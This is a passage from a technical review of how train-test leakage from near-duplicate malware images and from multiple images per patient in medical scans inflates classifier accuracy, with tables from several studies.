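This dependence on the rendering is a separate fault from leakage. A change of width could also stop a network from recognising leaked images, but that cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. About 15% of the Dumpware10 test images have a near-duplicate in training. Even if a network classified all of those correctly at its own width and misclassified them all at other widths, its accuracy would fall by only about 15 points, and the actual drop was 20.5. On MOTIF, at most about 22% of the pictures have any kind of copy in the collection, so copies could explain at most about 22 of the 33.1 points lost.

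Keeping copies together in a split prevents leakage, but the network is still trained and tested at one width. To remove the dependence on width, Larson and Leach trained a single network on all the versions of each training program. On Dumpware10, its accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.5% at every width, one or two points better than networks trained and tested at a single width. On MOTIF, it scored between 64.9% and 65.9%, at least as well as the single-width networks. Both tests used only widths that were in the training set, so they don't show how such a network would perform at a width it wasn't trained on.

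## Malware drawn as images: how much accuracy the copies account for

To measure how many points the copies add to the score, Larson and Leach trained networks on seven of their ten malware collections, once with the copies left in and once with them removed. The share of leaked images in a test set doesn't show this. They did not retrain on MalNet-Image, MalVis or MaleX, which have more than a million images each. Removing the copies lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the collections and made no measurable difference on the other two.

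### The same networks on two splits

For the ordinary split, Larson and Leach put a random 80% of each family's images into the training set and the rest into the test set. For the clean split, they first grouped exact and near-duplicates, using the same four-bit pHash limit as in their audit. They deleted all but one image from each group and divided the remaining images between training and test sets, family by family.

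They trained three networks of different design: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 (in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly) and ViT-B/16, which cuts a picture into square patches and learns how they relate. All three had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and they then went through the malware images 15 times. Each result is an average over three seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. For ResNet-50, there were six seeds on MOTIF and ten on AndroDex. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy in per cent and each network's drop in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

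| Collection | ResNet-50, random split | ResNet-50, one image per group | Drop, ResNet-50 | Drop, DenseNet-121 | Drop, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTIF | 63.4 | 52.9 | 10.5 ± 2.2 | 11.4 ± 4.7 | 10.9 ± 11.6 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 78.7 | 70.3 | 8.4 ± 1.9 | 7.9 ± 1.5 | 8.3 ± 2.2 |
| MaleVis | 96.4 | 90.3 | 6.1 ± 2.5 | 5.5 ± 2.5 | 5.9 ± 1.1 |
| Virus-MNIST | 92.3 | 87.1 | 5.3 ± 2.0 | 5.1 ± 1.0 | 5.3 ± 1.4 |
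| AndroDex | 96.3 | 92.7 | 3.7 ± 1.0 | 5.0 ± 4.9 | 5.3 ± 5.3 |
| Dumpware10 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.3 ± 2.2 | 1.8 ± 3.7 |
| Malimg | 99.6 | 99.1 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.8 | 0.6 ± 2.6 |

The drops in accuracy look larger when expressed as error rates. ResNet-50 misclassified 3.6% of the MaleVis test images on the random split and 9.7% on the clean one. On AndroDex, its error rate doubled.

The three networks lost similar amounts of accuracy on MalNet-Tiny, MaleVis and Virus-MNIST, so the drop depends much more on the collection than on the network. The largest drop was on MOTIF, but it does not correct any published score, because Larson and Leach generated those images themselves. Among the collections that other researchers use as images, accuracy fell most on MalNet-Tiny.

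The AndroDex result is reliable only for ResNet-50. With three runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean, so one unusual run can make it very wide. ResNet-50's drop was 2.9 ± 4.8 points after three runs and 3.7 ± 1.0 after ten. The other two networks had only three runs each, and Larson and Leach write that the intervals for both include zero. By the printed figures, both exclude zero, but by less than a tenth of a point, which is too little to rely on.

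### Why Malimg loses so little

Larson and Leach's audit found that about a third of Malimg's test images had near-duplicates in the training set, although they describe Malimg and Dumpware10 as the two collections with little or no leakage. Leakage probably has little effect on Malimg accuracy because the task is easy. The error rate on clean images is only 0.9%, so with a third of the images leaked, leakage can add at most 0.3 points to accuracy, which is less than the uncertainty in the measured drop.

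Malimg is easy even for a much simpler classifier. Larson and Leach shrank each picture to a 32-by-32-pixel grey thumbnail and gave its 1,024 brightness values to LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. On the random split, LightGBM scored 98.4%, compared with 99.6% for ResNet-50. A score near 99% on Malimg is therefore roughly right as an estimate for similar images, but it is little help in judging whether a new network is better than the old ones.

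On the random splits, LightGBM came within 5.1 points of ResNet-50 on every collection except MOTIF, where it was 15.6 points behind. Removing the copies widened the gap. On the five collections where ResNet-50 lost accuracy, LightGBM lost 6.6 to 17.5 points. The nearest-neighbour rule, applied to pHashes, lost 16.8 to 33.8 points. Larson and Leach conclude that ResNet-50 had learned to do more than match textures.

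Results on obfuscated programs in AndroDex support that conclusion. Obfuscation rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does. A network trained on the original programs scored 92.8% on originals and 79.2% on obfuscated versions, although no obfuscated image was identical to a training image. The 13.6-point drop is substantial, but a network that recognised only a fixed run of bytes, such as a shared header, should have done far worse.

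### The smaller training set

Removing copies also shrinks the training set, which could lower accuracy even if leakage had no effect. MaleVis loses 58% of its images this way and has only 4,757 left for training.

Larson and Leach tested this explanation by keeping the clean test set fixed and removing every near-duplicate of its images from the remaining pool. They then trained ResNet-50 on two kinds of training set from that pool, one with a single image per group and the other with random images and their duplicates. They compared the two at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the clean training set's size.

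The sets with duplicates were not significantly better at any size. At full size they were worse by 4.7 points on MaleVis and by 2.2 on both MalNet-Tiny and MOTIF, presumably because duplicates replaced distinct pictures. Training on the whole pool, which had 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images as the clean training set but no more groups, changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. On MaleVis, for example, it gave 90.6% instead of 90.3%. The missing duplicates therefore cannot explain drops of five to ten points.

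Face recognition provides similar evidence. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) searched for near-duplicates among 5.2 million training photographs of about 93,000 people. Removing 15.4% of the photographs as near-duplicates changed the network's average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of each person's photographs at random gave 97.18%. These differences are tiny, but the network lost no accuracy when trained without the near-duplicates, and it reached the original accuracy in about 24% fewer training steps.

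### Easier families and easier pictures

Leaked images may also come from families that are easier to classify. To allow for this, Larson and Leach compared leaked and clean test images within a single run on the random split, so the same trained network classified both. The network was right on at least 94.1% of the leaked images in every collection. Larson and Leach then reweighted the clean images to match the leaked images' mix of families, using only families with test images of both kinds.

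Large gaps remained after reweighting. They were 32.9 ± 4.5 points on MOTIF, 20.8 ± 1.2 on MalNet-Tiny, 20.4 ± 12.9 on MaleVis, 14.4 ± 5.5 on Virus-MNIST and 4.8 ± 1.8 on AndroDex. The gaps on Malimg and Dumpware10 were small and could be due to chance. On the published splits, the gaps were 22.0 ± 0.7 points for MalNet-Tiny and 15.8 ± 3.0 for MaleVis.

Multiplying the reweighted gap by the leaked share gives a second estimate of the points that copies add, which can be compared with the drop from retraining:

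| Collection | Split used for the gap | Leaked share | Gap after reweighting | Leaked share × gap | Drop in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalNet-Tiny | Published | 36.2% | 22.0 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| MaleVis | Published | 50.6% | 15.8 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Virus-MNIST | Random | at least 29% | 14.4 | at least 4.1 | 5.3 |
| AndroDex | Random | 44.3% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| MOTIF | Random | at most 22% | 32.9 | at most 7.2 | 10.5 |

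The leaked share for Virus-MNIST assumes that 80% of the images with an identical copy have one in the training set, and the share for MOTIF is the proportion of images with any copy in the collection. The two methods agree well on MalNet-Tiny and, given the uncertainty, on MaleVis and Virus-MNIST. On AndroDex and MOTIF, the drop from retraining is larger than the reweighting estimate. One likely reason is that removing duplicates also removes many test images from easy families, an effect the reweighting deliberately excludes. On MOTIF, copies probably account for no more than about seven points of the 10.5-point drop.

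Reweighting by family cannot correct for differences within a family. In a family such as Mydoom, where most programs form one tight cluster, the leaked images would come mainly from that cluster, which also contains the family's most typical images. A network might classify a typical image correctly even without training on a near-copy, so the gaps may still overstate the effect of the copies.

The retraining experiments allow a partial check on this, although Larson and Leach do not use them this way. An earlier control used the same clean test sets and equally large training sets with duplicates, but those duplicates could include copies of the test images. On MaleVis, accuracy was 85.2% when such copies were allowed and about 85.5% when they were not. On the other four collections, allowing them changed accuracy by between −0.1 and 1.2 points.

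These differences are surprisingly small, but the check is a weak one. A clean test set counts each group once, so few of its images have a copy that could be in training. In a random split, a group of 50 near-duplicates puts about ten images in the test set, and the network can get all ten right by recognising one picture. The check doesn't measure how well the network would do on those ten images without their near-duplicates in training. The random split certainly gives repeated pictures too much weight, but it is less certain how much of the advantage on them comes from memorisation.

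### A changed mix of families

Removing the copies takes far more images from some families than from others, which changes the composition of the test set. In one run on MaleVis, the share of the largest class, a category of legitimate software called Other, rose from 12.9% to 29.4%. In Malimg, the largest class went from 31.7% to 45.9%. If the class whose share grows is hard to recognise, overall accuracy falls even though the network does no worse on any class.

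Measures that give every class equal weight, such as balanced accuracy and macro-F1, are less sensitive to these shifts. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, each of which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the images assigned to a class that belong to it, and recall is the share of the class's images that the network identifies correctly.

Larson and Leach repeated the ResNet-50 runs to calculate macro-F1 and balanced accuracy. Macro-F1 fell by 15.1 ± 1.3 points on Virus-MNIST, 13.4 ± 11.2 on MaleVis, 11.1 ± 3.2 on MOTIF, 6.5 ± 2.9 on MalNet-Tiny and 4.3 ± 1.3 on AndroDex. The changes on Malimg and Dumpware10 were again within the range of chance. Balanced accuracy also fell by more than chance would explain on the first five collections, but not on these two. Class balance therefore does not explain the drops in general, though it may explain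 part of the drop on MaleVis, where the class mix changed a great deal and the interval for macro-F1 is very wide. On Virus-MNIST, macro-F1 fell nearly three times as much as accuracy, which suggests that results worsened most for the smaller classes.

A few families disappear from the test set. Obfuscator.AD and Autorun.K in Malimg each consist of a single group, so only one image of each remains, and it cannot be in both the training and test sets. Yuner.A in Malimg and VBA in MaleVis also have too few distinct images to leave one for testing. A clean score on Malimg therefore covers only 22 of its 25 families. The ordinary score includes the other three, but for them it mostly measures whether the network recognises a picture it has already seen.

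### The threshold and the quality of training

The size of a drop also depends on which images count as near-duplicates. Larson and Leach rebuilt the MaleVis splits with different limits on the pHash distance and retrained ResNet-50 each time:

| Maximum pHash distance | Drop in accuracy on MaleVis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 5.9 points |
| 4 | 6.1 points |
| 8 | 7.3 points |

Even grouping only images with identical pHashes gives a drop of 3.7 points, and the drop doubles across the table as the limit loosens. A looser limit removes more copies, but it may also remove ordinary variants of a family, which a classifier can reasonably be expected to recognise from their relatives. No single figure therefore isolates the copies' effect on the score. The sweep covers only MaleVis and has no intervals, so the small difference between limits of 2 and 4 may be chance.

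Poorly trained networks could also exaggerate the problem, because a network that has learned little about the families makes many errors on clean images but may still recognise copies. To rule this out, Larson and Leach compared their scores on the random split with published ones. Their scores were higher on Malimg (99.6% against 98.1%), Dumpware10 (98.0% against 96.4%) and Virus-MNIST (92.3% against roughly 80%).

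MaleVis's makers report 97.5% accuracy on a test that leaves out the class Other, which holds images of legitimate software. ResNet-50 scored 97.1% on the same 3,644 malware images. Including the 1,482 images in Other lowered its accuracy to 87.7%, because it classified only 64.5% of them correctly. Other makes up 29% of the published test images but only 4% of the training images. MalNet-Tiny, AndroDex and MOTIF have no comparable published accuracy, so this comparison does not cover the two collections with the largest drops.

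### Testing on later malware

People usually want a malware classifier to work on programs that appear after it is trained. To test this on MOTIF, Larson and Leach trained on programs that first appeared up to January 2020 and tested on 299 later ones from 53 families. They also made random splits with the same number of training and test programs in each family. ResNet-50 scored 20.6 ± 5.8% on the split by date and 45.4 ± 3.8% on the random splits.

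Splitting by date reduces the share of leaked test images from about 18% in the random splits to 2.3%, because few later programs have near-duplicates among the earlier ones. But it also tests the network on malware that has changed since the training period, so the 25-point difference reflects both the reduced leakage and the change in malware.

The leaked shares differ by about 16 percentage points, so the copies can account for at most about 16 of the 25 points, and only if the network classified every extra leaked image correctly and would otherwise have got them all wrong. If leakage instead raises accuracy on those images by 33 points, the gap between leaked and clean MOTIF images, the copies account for about five points. Most of the difference therefore probably comes from changes in the malware itself.

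Researchers have found similar differences with classifiers that do not use pictures. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) studied 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. One of the classifiers it tested was Drebin, a linear method that uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the functions it calls. Drebin's F1 score for malware was 0.85 in ten-fold cross-validation, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones.

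Kan and colleagues attribute the higher cross-validation score to changes in malware over time combined with the similarity of programs within a family. In ten-fold cross-validation, the training set is likely to contain at least one member of every family, but a detector in use must also classify programs from families that did not exist when it was trained. Removing near-duplicates would not correct this, because training on one member of a family can help a classifier recognise another even when the two are not near-duplicates.

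### Copies matter less in some tests of Android apps

In five-fold cross-validation on MOTIF, LightGBM scored 73.9% using the 2,381 measurements that Joyce and colleagues supply for each program, while ResNet-50 scored 63.6% on the same folds using byteplot images. Larson and Leach found that removing duplicates did not lower the score from the measurements, but only 2.2% of the programs had near-duplicate measurements, so there was little to remove. A better test would be to remove the programs with near-duplicate images and see whether the score from the measurements also falls. If it did, that would mean those programs are easy to classify.

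The main evidence that duplicates do little harm comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Sample Duplication in Machine-Learning-Based Android Malware Detection*. They used Drebin's features to separate malicious from harmless apps in three collections. In one, also called Drebin, 40% of the malicious apps share their code file with at least one other. For each collection, they built one set without duplicate code and another of the same size with duplicates, then ran ten-fold cross-validation on both. They repeated the comparison, treating apps as duplicates if they had identical instruction sequences or identical function calls. Duplicates usually raised the scores, but never by more than about 1.3 points on any measure.

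Zhao and colleagues call the reason for this small effect unclear, but their figures suggest two. One is that the classifier still received many duplicates from the cleaned sets, so the experiment measured the effect of reducing duplication rather than eliminating it. After they removed repeated code from the Drebin collection, 27% of the malicious apps still had the same features as another app, compared with 57% in the set with repeats.

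The other reason the rise was small is that the task was easy, which left little room for improvement. The classifier detected 94.9% of the malicious apps in the cleaned Drebin set and 95.8% in the set with repeats. If it detected every app that had a duplicate, it must have detected about 93% of the others in the cleaned set. Raising the share of duplicates from 27% to 57% could then have added only about two points, compared with the 0.9 observed. Telling malicious from harmless apps is also a coarser task than naming one of dozens or hundreds of families.

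In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the test set fixed and replaced up to half of the distinct malicious apps in training with duplicates. The accuracy of a support vector machine, the linear method that Drebin uses, changed by at most 0.2 points, while that of decision trees fell by up to 2.5. This agrees with the finding from malware pictures that duplicates in training are no substitute for distinct examples. Duplicates had a larger effect when programs sorted malware into families without using labels. With duplicates present, agreement with the true families rose by 8.6 points in one case and fell by 20.5 in another.

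Later work on Android apps found clearer effects by removing duplicates from the test set. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) filtered out apps whose features were nearly the same as another app's, which removed almost half of the malware. Most of the detectors it compares then scored lower. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, removed test apps whose features matched those of a training app. Balanced accuracy fell in most cases, and in one of their case studies a different model performed best.

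## Retinal scans and malaria cells: many images from one patient

Medical images of one patient are related even when none is a copy of another, so a search for duplicates misses most of them. Putting such images in both the training and test sets has raised accuracy by as much as 30 points on retinal scans and more than 40 on brain scans, but by only about 1.5 on malaria cells.

### How one patient becomes many images

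Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a three-dimensional picture of tissue such as the retina. The machine records the volume as a stack of flat slices, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the head or heart produces similar stacks. Many researchers train their networks on single slices because whole volumes require more powerful hardware and each volume provides many slices to train on.

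Neighbouring OCT slices can be as little as 18 micrometres apart. They show nearly the same structures and contain similar noise, according to Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*. But they are separate measurements of separate tissue, so their pixel hashes differ.

To make malaria images, a technician spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide and dyes it so that parasites look purple and red blood cells look pink. Software then cuts out each red cell as a separate picture. Hou, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MalariaNet* that different cells from one slide share a batch of dye, a lamp, a focus setting and a background. Images of leukaemia cells from one patient have the same problem. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests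 that this problem may partly explain why scores on one leukaemia collection rose from modest in the original competition to nearly perfect in later studies that split by image.

A patient often contributes a dozen images or more. One brain-tumour collection has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, or about 13 each, according to *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*. If a shuffle randomly assigns 13 images of one patient to five folds, a given test image has a (1/5)¹² chance, or about one in 244 million, of having none of the other 12 in training. An image-level split of such a collection therefore tests the classifier almost entirely on patients whose other images it was trained on.

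Keeping each volume whole is not always enough. If a patient had two scans of the same piece of tissue, the two volumes will look alike, and both must go in the same set, training or test.

### Retinal and breast tissue scans

Tampu and colleagues measured the effect on three public collections of OCT slices. AIIMS contains 18,480 slices of healthy and cancerous breast tissue from 45 people. Srinivasan's collection has 3,231 retinal slices, also from 45 people, who have either healthy eyes or one of two diseases. Kermany's much larger collection has retinal slices in four classes and comes in two widely used releases, versions 2 and 3.

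The network was LightOCT, a small design with two layers of image filters. For each collection, the researchers compared an image-level split with one that kept volumes or patients whole. They trained 50 networks on each kind of split, through ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Collection | Image-level split | Split by patient or volume | Drop |
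|---|---|---|---|
| AIIMS, breast tissue | 97.8 ± 2.1 | 93.5 ± 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Srinivasan, retina | 89.9 ± 2.9 | 60.3 ± 7.8 | 29.6 |
| Kermany version 2, retina | 77.0 ± 1.9 | 66.9 ± 2.3 | 10.1 |
| Kermany version 3, retina | 73.8 ± 1.9 | 67.1 ± 2.1 | 6.7 |

Leakage inflates accuracy least for breast tissue, which Tampu and colleagues attribute to the task being easier. Accuracy on new volumes is already 93.5%, so leakage could add at most 6.5 percentage points.

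The 29.6-point drop is a rough figure. Srinivasan's collection has about 72 slices per person, and the test set held 250 slices per class, so each class in the patient-level test came from only three or four people. Both retinal collections also include flipped and rotated copies of images. Tampu and colleagues did not check whether versions of the same slice were in both the training and test sets, so part of the drop may come from these copies rather than from different slices of the same patient.

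A better network might also have lost less accuracy. LightOCT's designers had reported more than 98.8% on Srinivasan's data without splitting volumes or patients between training and test sets, while Tampu and colleagues got 60.3% with the same design. Tampu's team suspects that some published scores contain unreported leakage, but they did not tune the network for each collection, so weak training could also explain the gap. If a network gets 96.6% of new patients' slices right, as Kermany's team reported on version 3, patient overlap can add at most 3.4 points to its score.

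### An official split with 92% overlap

Each release of Kermany's collection comes with its own training and test sets. The file names appear to include a patient number, so Tampu and colleagues could check both splits automatically. In version 2, 92% of the 968 test images belong to patients who also have images in the training set, while in version 3 none do. LightOCT scored 91.1% on version 2's official split and 70.4% on version 3's.

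Patient overlap alone does not explain the 91.1%, because a random image-level split of version 2 also puts most patients in both the training and test sets, and it gave only 77.0%. Tampu and colleagues say that the official split overlaps in images as well as patients, and they found pairs of very similar slices by eye. *TPA-ConvNeXt*, a study of a new retinal classifier, compared file hashes in a release of this collection with about as many images and found a few exact duplicates between the training and test sets, too few to add 14 points. The official test images may be easier, and the cross-validated networks trained on fewer images.

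Version 3 has not replaced the older split. *HalluciGuard-eye*, which describes a method for detecting false statements by AI systems that interpret eye images, calls its copy of the collection "patient-independent". That copy has 83,484 training images, the same number as version 2.

### Brain scans with real and random labels

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested how well networks could tell people with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They drew 100 patients and 100 healthy people from each of three public collections: OASIS and ADNI for Alzheimer's, and PPMI for newly diagnosed Parkinson's. To see what happens in small studies, they added Versilia, a private Parkinson's collection of 34 people, and ten random 34-person subsets of OASIS.

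From each brain scan they kept the eight horizontal slices with the most varied grey levels. They trained three pretrained networks, two variants of VGG16 and a ResNet-18, using nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the training settings and an outer round measures accuracy. The paper gives the number of folds as five in one place and ten in another, but this makes little difference here, because even with five, only one test slice in 78,125 would have none of the other seven slices from its scan in the training set.

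For a further experiment, they gave each of the 200 people from OASIS a random label, "patient" or "healthy", which all eight of that person's slices then carried. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the three networks:

| Data | People | Split by person | Split by slice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 67.0 | 96.7 | 29.7 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 68.4 | 95.8 | 27.4 |
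| OASIS subsets, Alzheimer's | 34 | 55.4 | 99.2 | 43.8 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47.7 | 94.8 | 47.1 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 49.4 | 95.5 | 46.1 |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 51.1 | 94.8 | 43.7 |

With random labels, the networks still scored 94.8% when the data was split by slice. They could do this only by recognising people, because the labels contained no information about the disease. With real labels they scored 96.7% on the same scans, so a score of about 95% on this test is no evidence that a network can detect Alzheimer's. For Parkinson's, the networks also scored about 95% when the data was split by slice, but they did no better than guessing on new people.

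Shrinking the study from 200 people to 34 raised the score from splitting by slice from 96.7% to 99.2%, while accuracy on new people fell from 67.0% to 55.4%. Shulman's drone recordings showed a similar pattern. Each source's label is easier to learn when there are fewer sources. Small clinical studies are therefore likely to report the highest scores even though their classifiers do worst on new people.

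Yagis and colleagues report a largest gap of 55 points, from one VGG16 variant on Versilia that was only 43% accurate on new people, worse than guessing. Better training might also shrink the gaps, because most of the networks fitted their training slices almost perfectly and had clearly overfitted. In a separate study they cite, of 666 people from ADNI, the gap was smaller but still very large, with balanced accuracy of 79% when the data were split by person and up to 100% when split by slice.

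Published work contains the same error. Yagis and colleagues list nine studies of Alzheimer's disease or its early stages that clearly split their data by slice, with accuracies from 90.5% to 99.9%. One of them reported 96.25% with VGG16 on the same 200 OASIS scans. Yagis and colleagues trained two VGG16 variants on those scans and got about 66% on new people.

### A random-label test for leakage

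Tampu and colleagues also trained networks on randomly labelled OCT slices, hoping to find leakage automatically. They scored the networks against the true labels of the test slices using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. They then compared each score with the scores of 10,000 sets of random guesses, reasoning that a network trained on meaningless labels should do no better.

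The result was inconclusive. The official split of Kermany version 2, with its 92% overlap, gave a p-value of 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the other collections were much larger, although some of those splits also had patients in both the training and test sets. Tampu and colleagues conclude that the method needs more research.

The design they describe probably could not have worked well. A network that has memorised a training slice will give a similar test slice the same random label, which matches the true label only by chance. In the experiment on brain scans, each person's test slices had the same random label as their training slices, so a network that recognised the person was scored as correct. A random-label test can therefore reveal leakage if all of a patient's images share one random label and the scoring uses those labels too.

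### Hearts that a network can tell apart

A cardiac MRI study asked directly whether a network can identify patients. Glavaški and Velicki (2022), in *More slices, less truth*, used heart scans of 45 people in four groups: two types of heart failure, thickened heart muscle, and healthy. They trained a ResNet-50 to name the group and tested it either on a random tenth of the images or on all the images of one held-out patient per group. They repeated the comparison with the patient's sex as the class, and ran everything with and without images that show the whole chest:

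| Task | Whole-chest images | Error, random images | Error, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease group | Included | 2.06% | 46.80% |
| Disease group | Left out | 1.29% | 49.09% |
| Sex | Included | 0.96% | 16.02% |
| Sex | Left out | 0.30% | 23.56% |

Glavaški and Velicki say errors were ten times higher on held-out patients, but by their own figures they were 17 to 78 times higher. Neither number deserves much weight, because the disease test used four patients and the sex test two, so one unusual heart could change the error rate by many percentage points. In a second experiment, they tried nine networks on more uniform images from two of the groups, again testing on one patient from each group. With data augmentation, the networks' error rates ranged from 30% to 54%, while guessing would give 50%.

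The identification test is more informative. The network made fewer errors when identifying which of the 45 people an image came from (1.53% of random test images) than when choosing among four disease groups (2.06%). Since each person belongs to one group, a network that recognises the person can name the disease group without assessing the heart. Glavaški and Velicki also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the network's worst mistakes, and these were always structures around the heart.

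### Malaria cells: a much smaller drop

The malaria collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contains 27,558 pictures of single cells, half of them infected, from about 200 slides. Researchers nearly always split it at random by cell. Hou and colleagues also did this in an early version of their work on MalariaNet, a network small enough to run on a cheap microcontroller. They then repeated the experiments with a group-disjoint split, using case numbers in the file names to keep all the cells from a case in the same set.

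MalariaNet's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 95.6% on the clean split. The standard deviation across three seeds on that split was 1.0 points, so the 1.5-point drop could be partly or wholly chance. Seven other networks also scored lower on the clean split, by 0.25 to 1.24 points. Hou and colleagues base their argument on the fact that all eight networks scored lower, but they note that the results are not independent because all the networks trained on the same slides.

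The effect may be small because recognising a slide reveals little about whether a particular cell on it is infected. All the slices of a brain scan share one label, so identifying the person is enough to predict it. But a person with malaria also has many uninfected red cells, so a network that recognises the slide must still detect the parasite. The task is also easy enough that accuracy on new slides was 95.6%, so leakage could add at most 4.4 points.

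Photographs of the two eyes of one patient support the first explanation. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied a collection with one photograph of each eye from more than 3,300 patients. A patient's two photographs share a camera and a light source, and the eyes share pigmentation and the shape of the blood vessels. But averaged over seven disease categories, 44% of patients with a disease had it in only one eye, so the label of one eye doesn't reliably predict the label of the other. Ullah and colleagues trained networks on splits by photograph and by patient, then tested both on the same eyes. Having the other eye in training raised macro-AUC by 1.2 points. Macro-AUC is the average over diseases of the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy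 one.

Cells from the same slide are not independent, which also makes the malaria score less certain than it would be with the same number of independent cells. The clean test sets had between 3,320 and 4,719 cells from 30 groups. Treating the cells as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points around the accuracy. When Hou and colleagues resampled whole slides, the interval widened to ±1.2 points for two seeds and ±3.3 for the third. At worst, the variance was 27 times what independent cells would give, so 4,719 cells gave an estimate about as precise as 175 independent cells would. *PathoSafe*, which uses the same cells, shows that this clustering also breaks statistical guarantees of a classifier's reliability that assume independent cells.

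### Choosing between models

A bias of 1.5 points would hardly matter if it were the same for every network, but the order of the networks changed too. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations for the clean split:

| Network | Weights | Split by cell | Split by slide | Rank by cell | Rank by slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 340,000 | 97.58 | 96.56 ± 0.36 | 1 | 2 |
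| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.52 million | 97.37 | 96.13 ± 0.80 | 2 | 4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.01 million | 97.22 | 96.75 ± 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| MalariaNet | 21,000 | 97.06 | 95.61 ± 1.02 | 4 | 7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.23 million | 96.90 | 96.51 ± 0.51 | 5 | 3 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 89,000 | 96.69 | 95.83 ± 0.71 | 6 | 6 |
| SingleStream | 8,000 | 96.28 | 95.37 ± 1.16 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 million | 96.15 | 95.90 ± 1.19 | 8 | 5 |

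On the split by cell, MalariaNet seemed to match MobileNetV2 with about a hundredth as many weights. On the split by slide, it was 0.9 points behind. Most of these differences are within the noise, so the ranking from the split by slide is not reliable either, and we can't tell which of the top four networks is the most accurate.

Splitting by cell hides that uncertainty. MalariaNet's accuracy varied by only 0.45 points between seeds on that split, less than half as much as on the clean one. A random split by cell tests on cells from nearly the same slides every time, whereas a split by slide changes which patients are in the test set. Small differences between designs therefore look more reliable on the leaky test than they are.

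Such differences had seemed to justify MalariaNet's design. One part picks out the colours of the dye, another detects parasites at several sizes, and a gate weighs the two. Hou and colleagues removed or simplified each of these in turn, and also compared the full network with SingleStream, which has none of them. The full network beat every alternative by 0.37 to 0.78 points on the split by cell, but on the split by slide the differences ranged from −0.08 to 0.24 points.

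Hou and colleagues conclude that leakage produced the apparent gains. Chance could have produced some of them, since even on the leaky split they were at most twice the variation between seeds. The clean test doesn't rule out a true gain of a few tenths of a point, but it removes the evidence that any of the three parts is worth including.

A larger gain also mostly disappeared when the training data were split by slide instead of by cell. Hou and colleagues had built a variant of MalariaNet that classifies a cell by comparing its embedding with a typical embedding for each class. They tested it on 5,452 cells from another laboratory, infected with a different species of the parasite. After training on the split by cell, the variant scored 70.8% and the original 63.8%, a gain of 7.0 points. After training on the split by slide, the scores were 55.0% and 53.2%, a gain of 1.8 points with a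 standard deviation of about 5.5, and the variant was worse for one of the three seeds.

This must come from how the networks were trained, not from leaked test images, because the cells from the other laboratory were never in the training set. A split by cell lets a network learn from nearly all 200 slides, while a split by slide limits it to about 140. The split also affects when training stops. Hou and colleagues stopped each run once accuracy on a separate validation set no longer improved, and under the split by cell that set contained cells from the training slides. They do not separate these two causes. In any case, both scores after clean training are close to the 55% a program would get by calling every cell uninfected, so there was little robustness to compare.

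One comparison between designs did hold up. When Hou and colleagues degraded the test images with blur, noise and colour casts, MalariaNet lost 21.8 points and SingleStream lost 28.6, and MalariaNet did better with all three seeds.

Even with a clean split, scores on the NIH cells are a poor predictor of accuracy on cells from other laboratories. On cells of the same parasite species from a European laboratory, MalariaNet scored 79.5%, about 16 points lower than on new slides from the NIH collection. Part of that drop may come from the way Hou and colleagues cut out the uninfected cells, but the whole drop is far larger than the 1.5 points attributed to leakage.

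### How often studies report the split

Readers can allow for patient overlap only if a paper says how the images were split, and many papers do not. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on networks that look for bone loss in dental X-rays, where a full set has 14 to 20 images per patient. Only four publications confirmed that no patient was in both the training and the test set. The other 12 either split by image or did not say. Only two of the 16 tested their networks on images from another source.

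The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* likewise found that most studies did not explicitly report a patient-level split. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies and found that only about 4% had tested their models on an independent group of patients.

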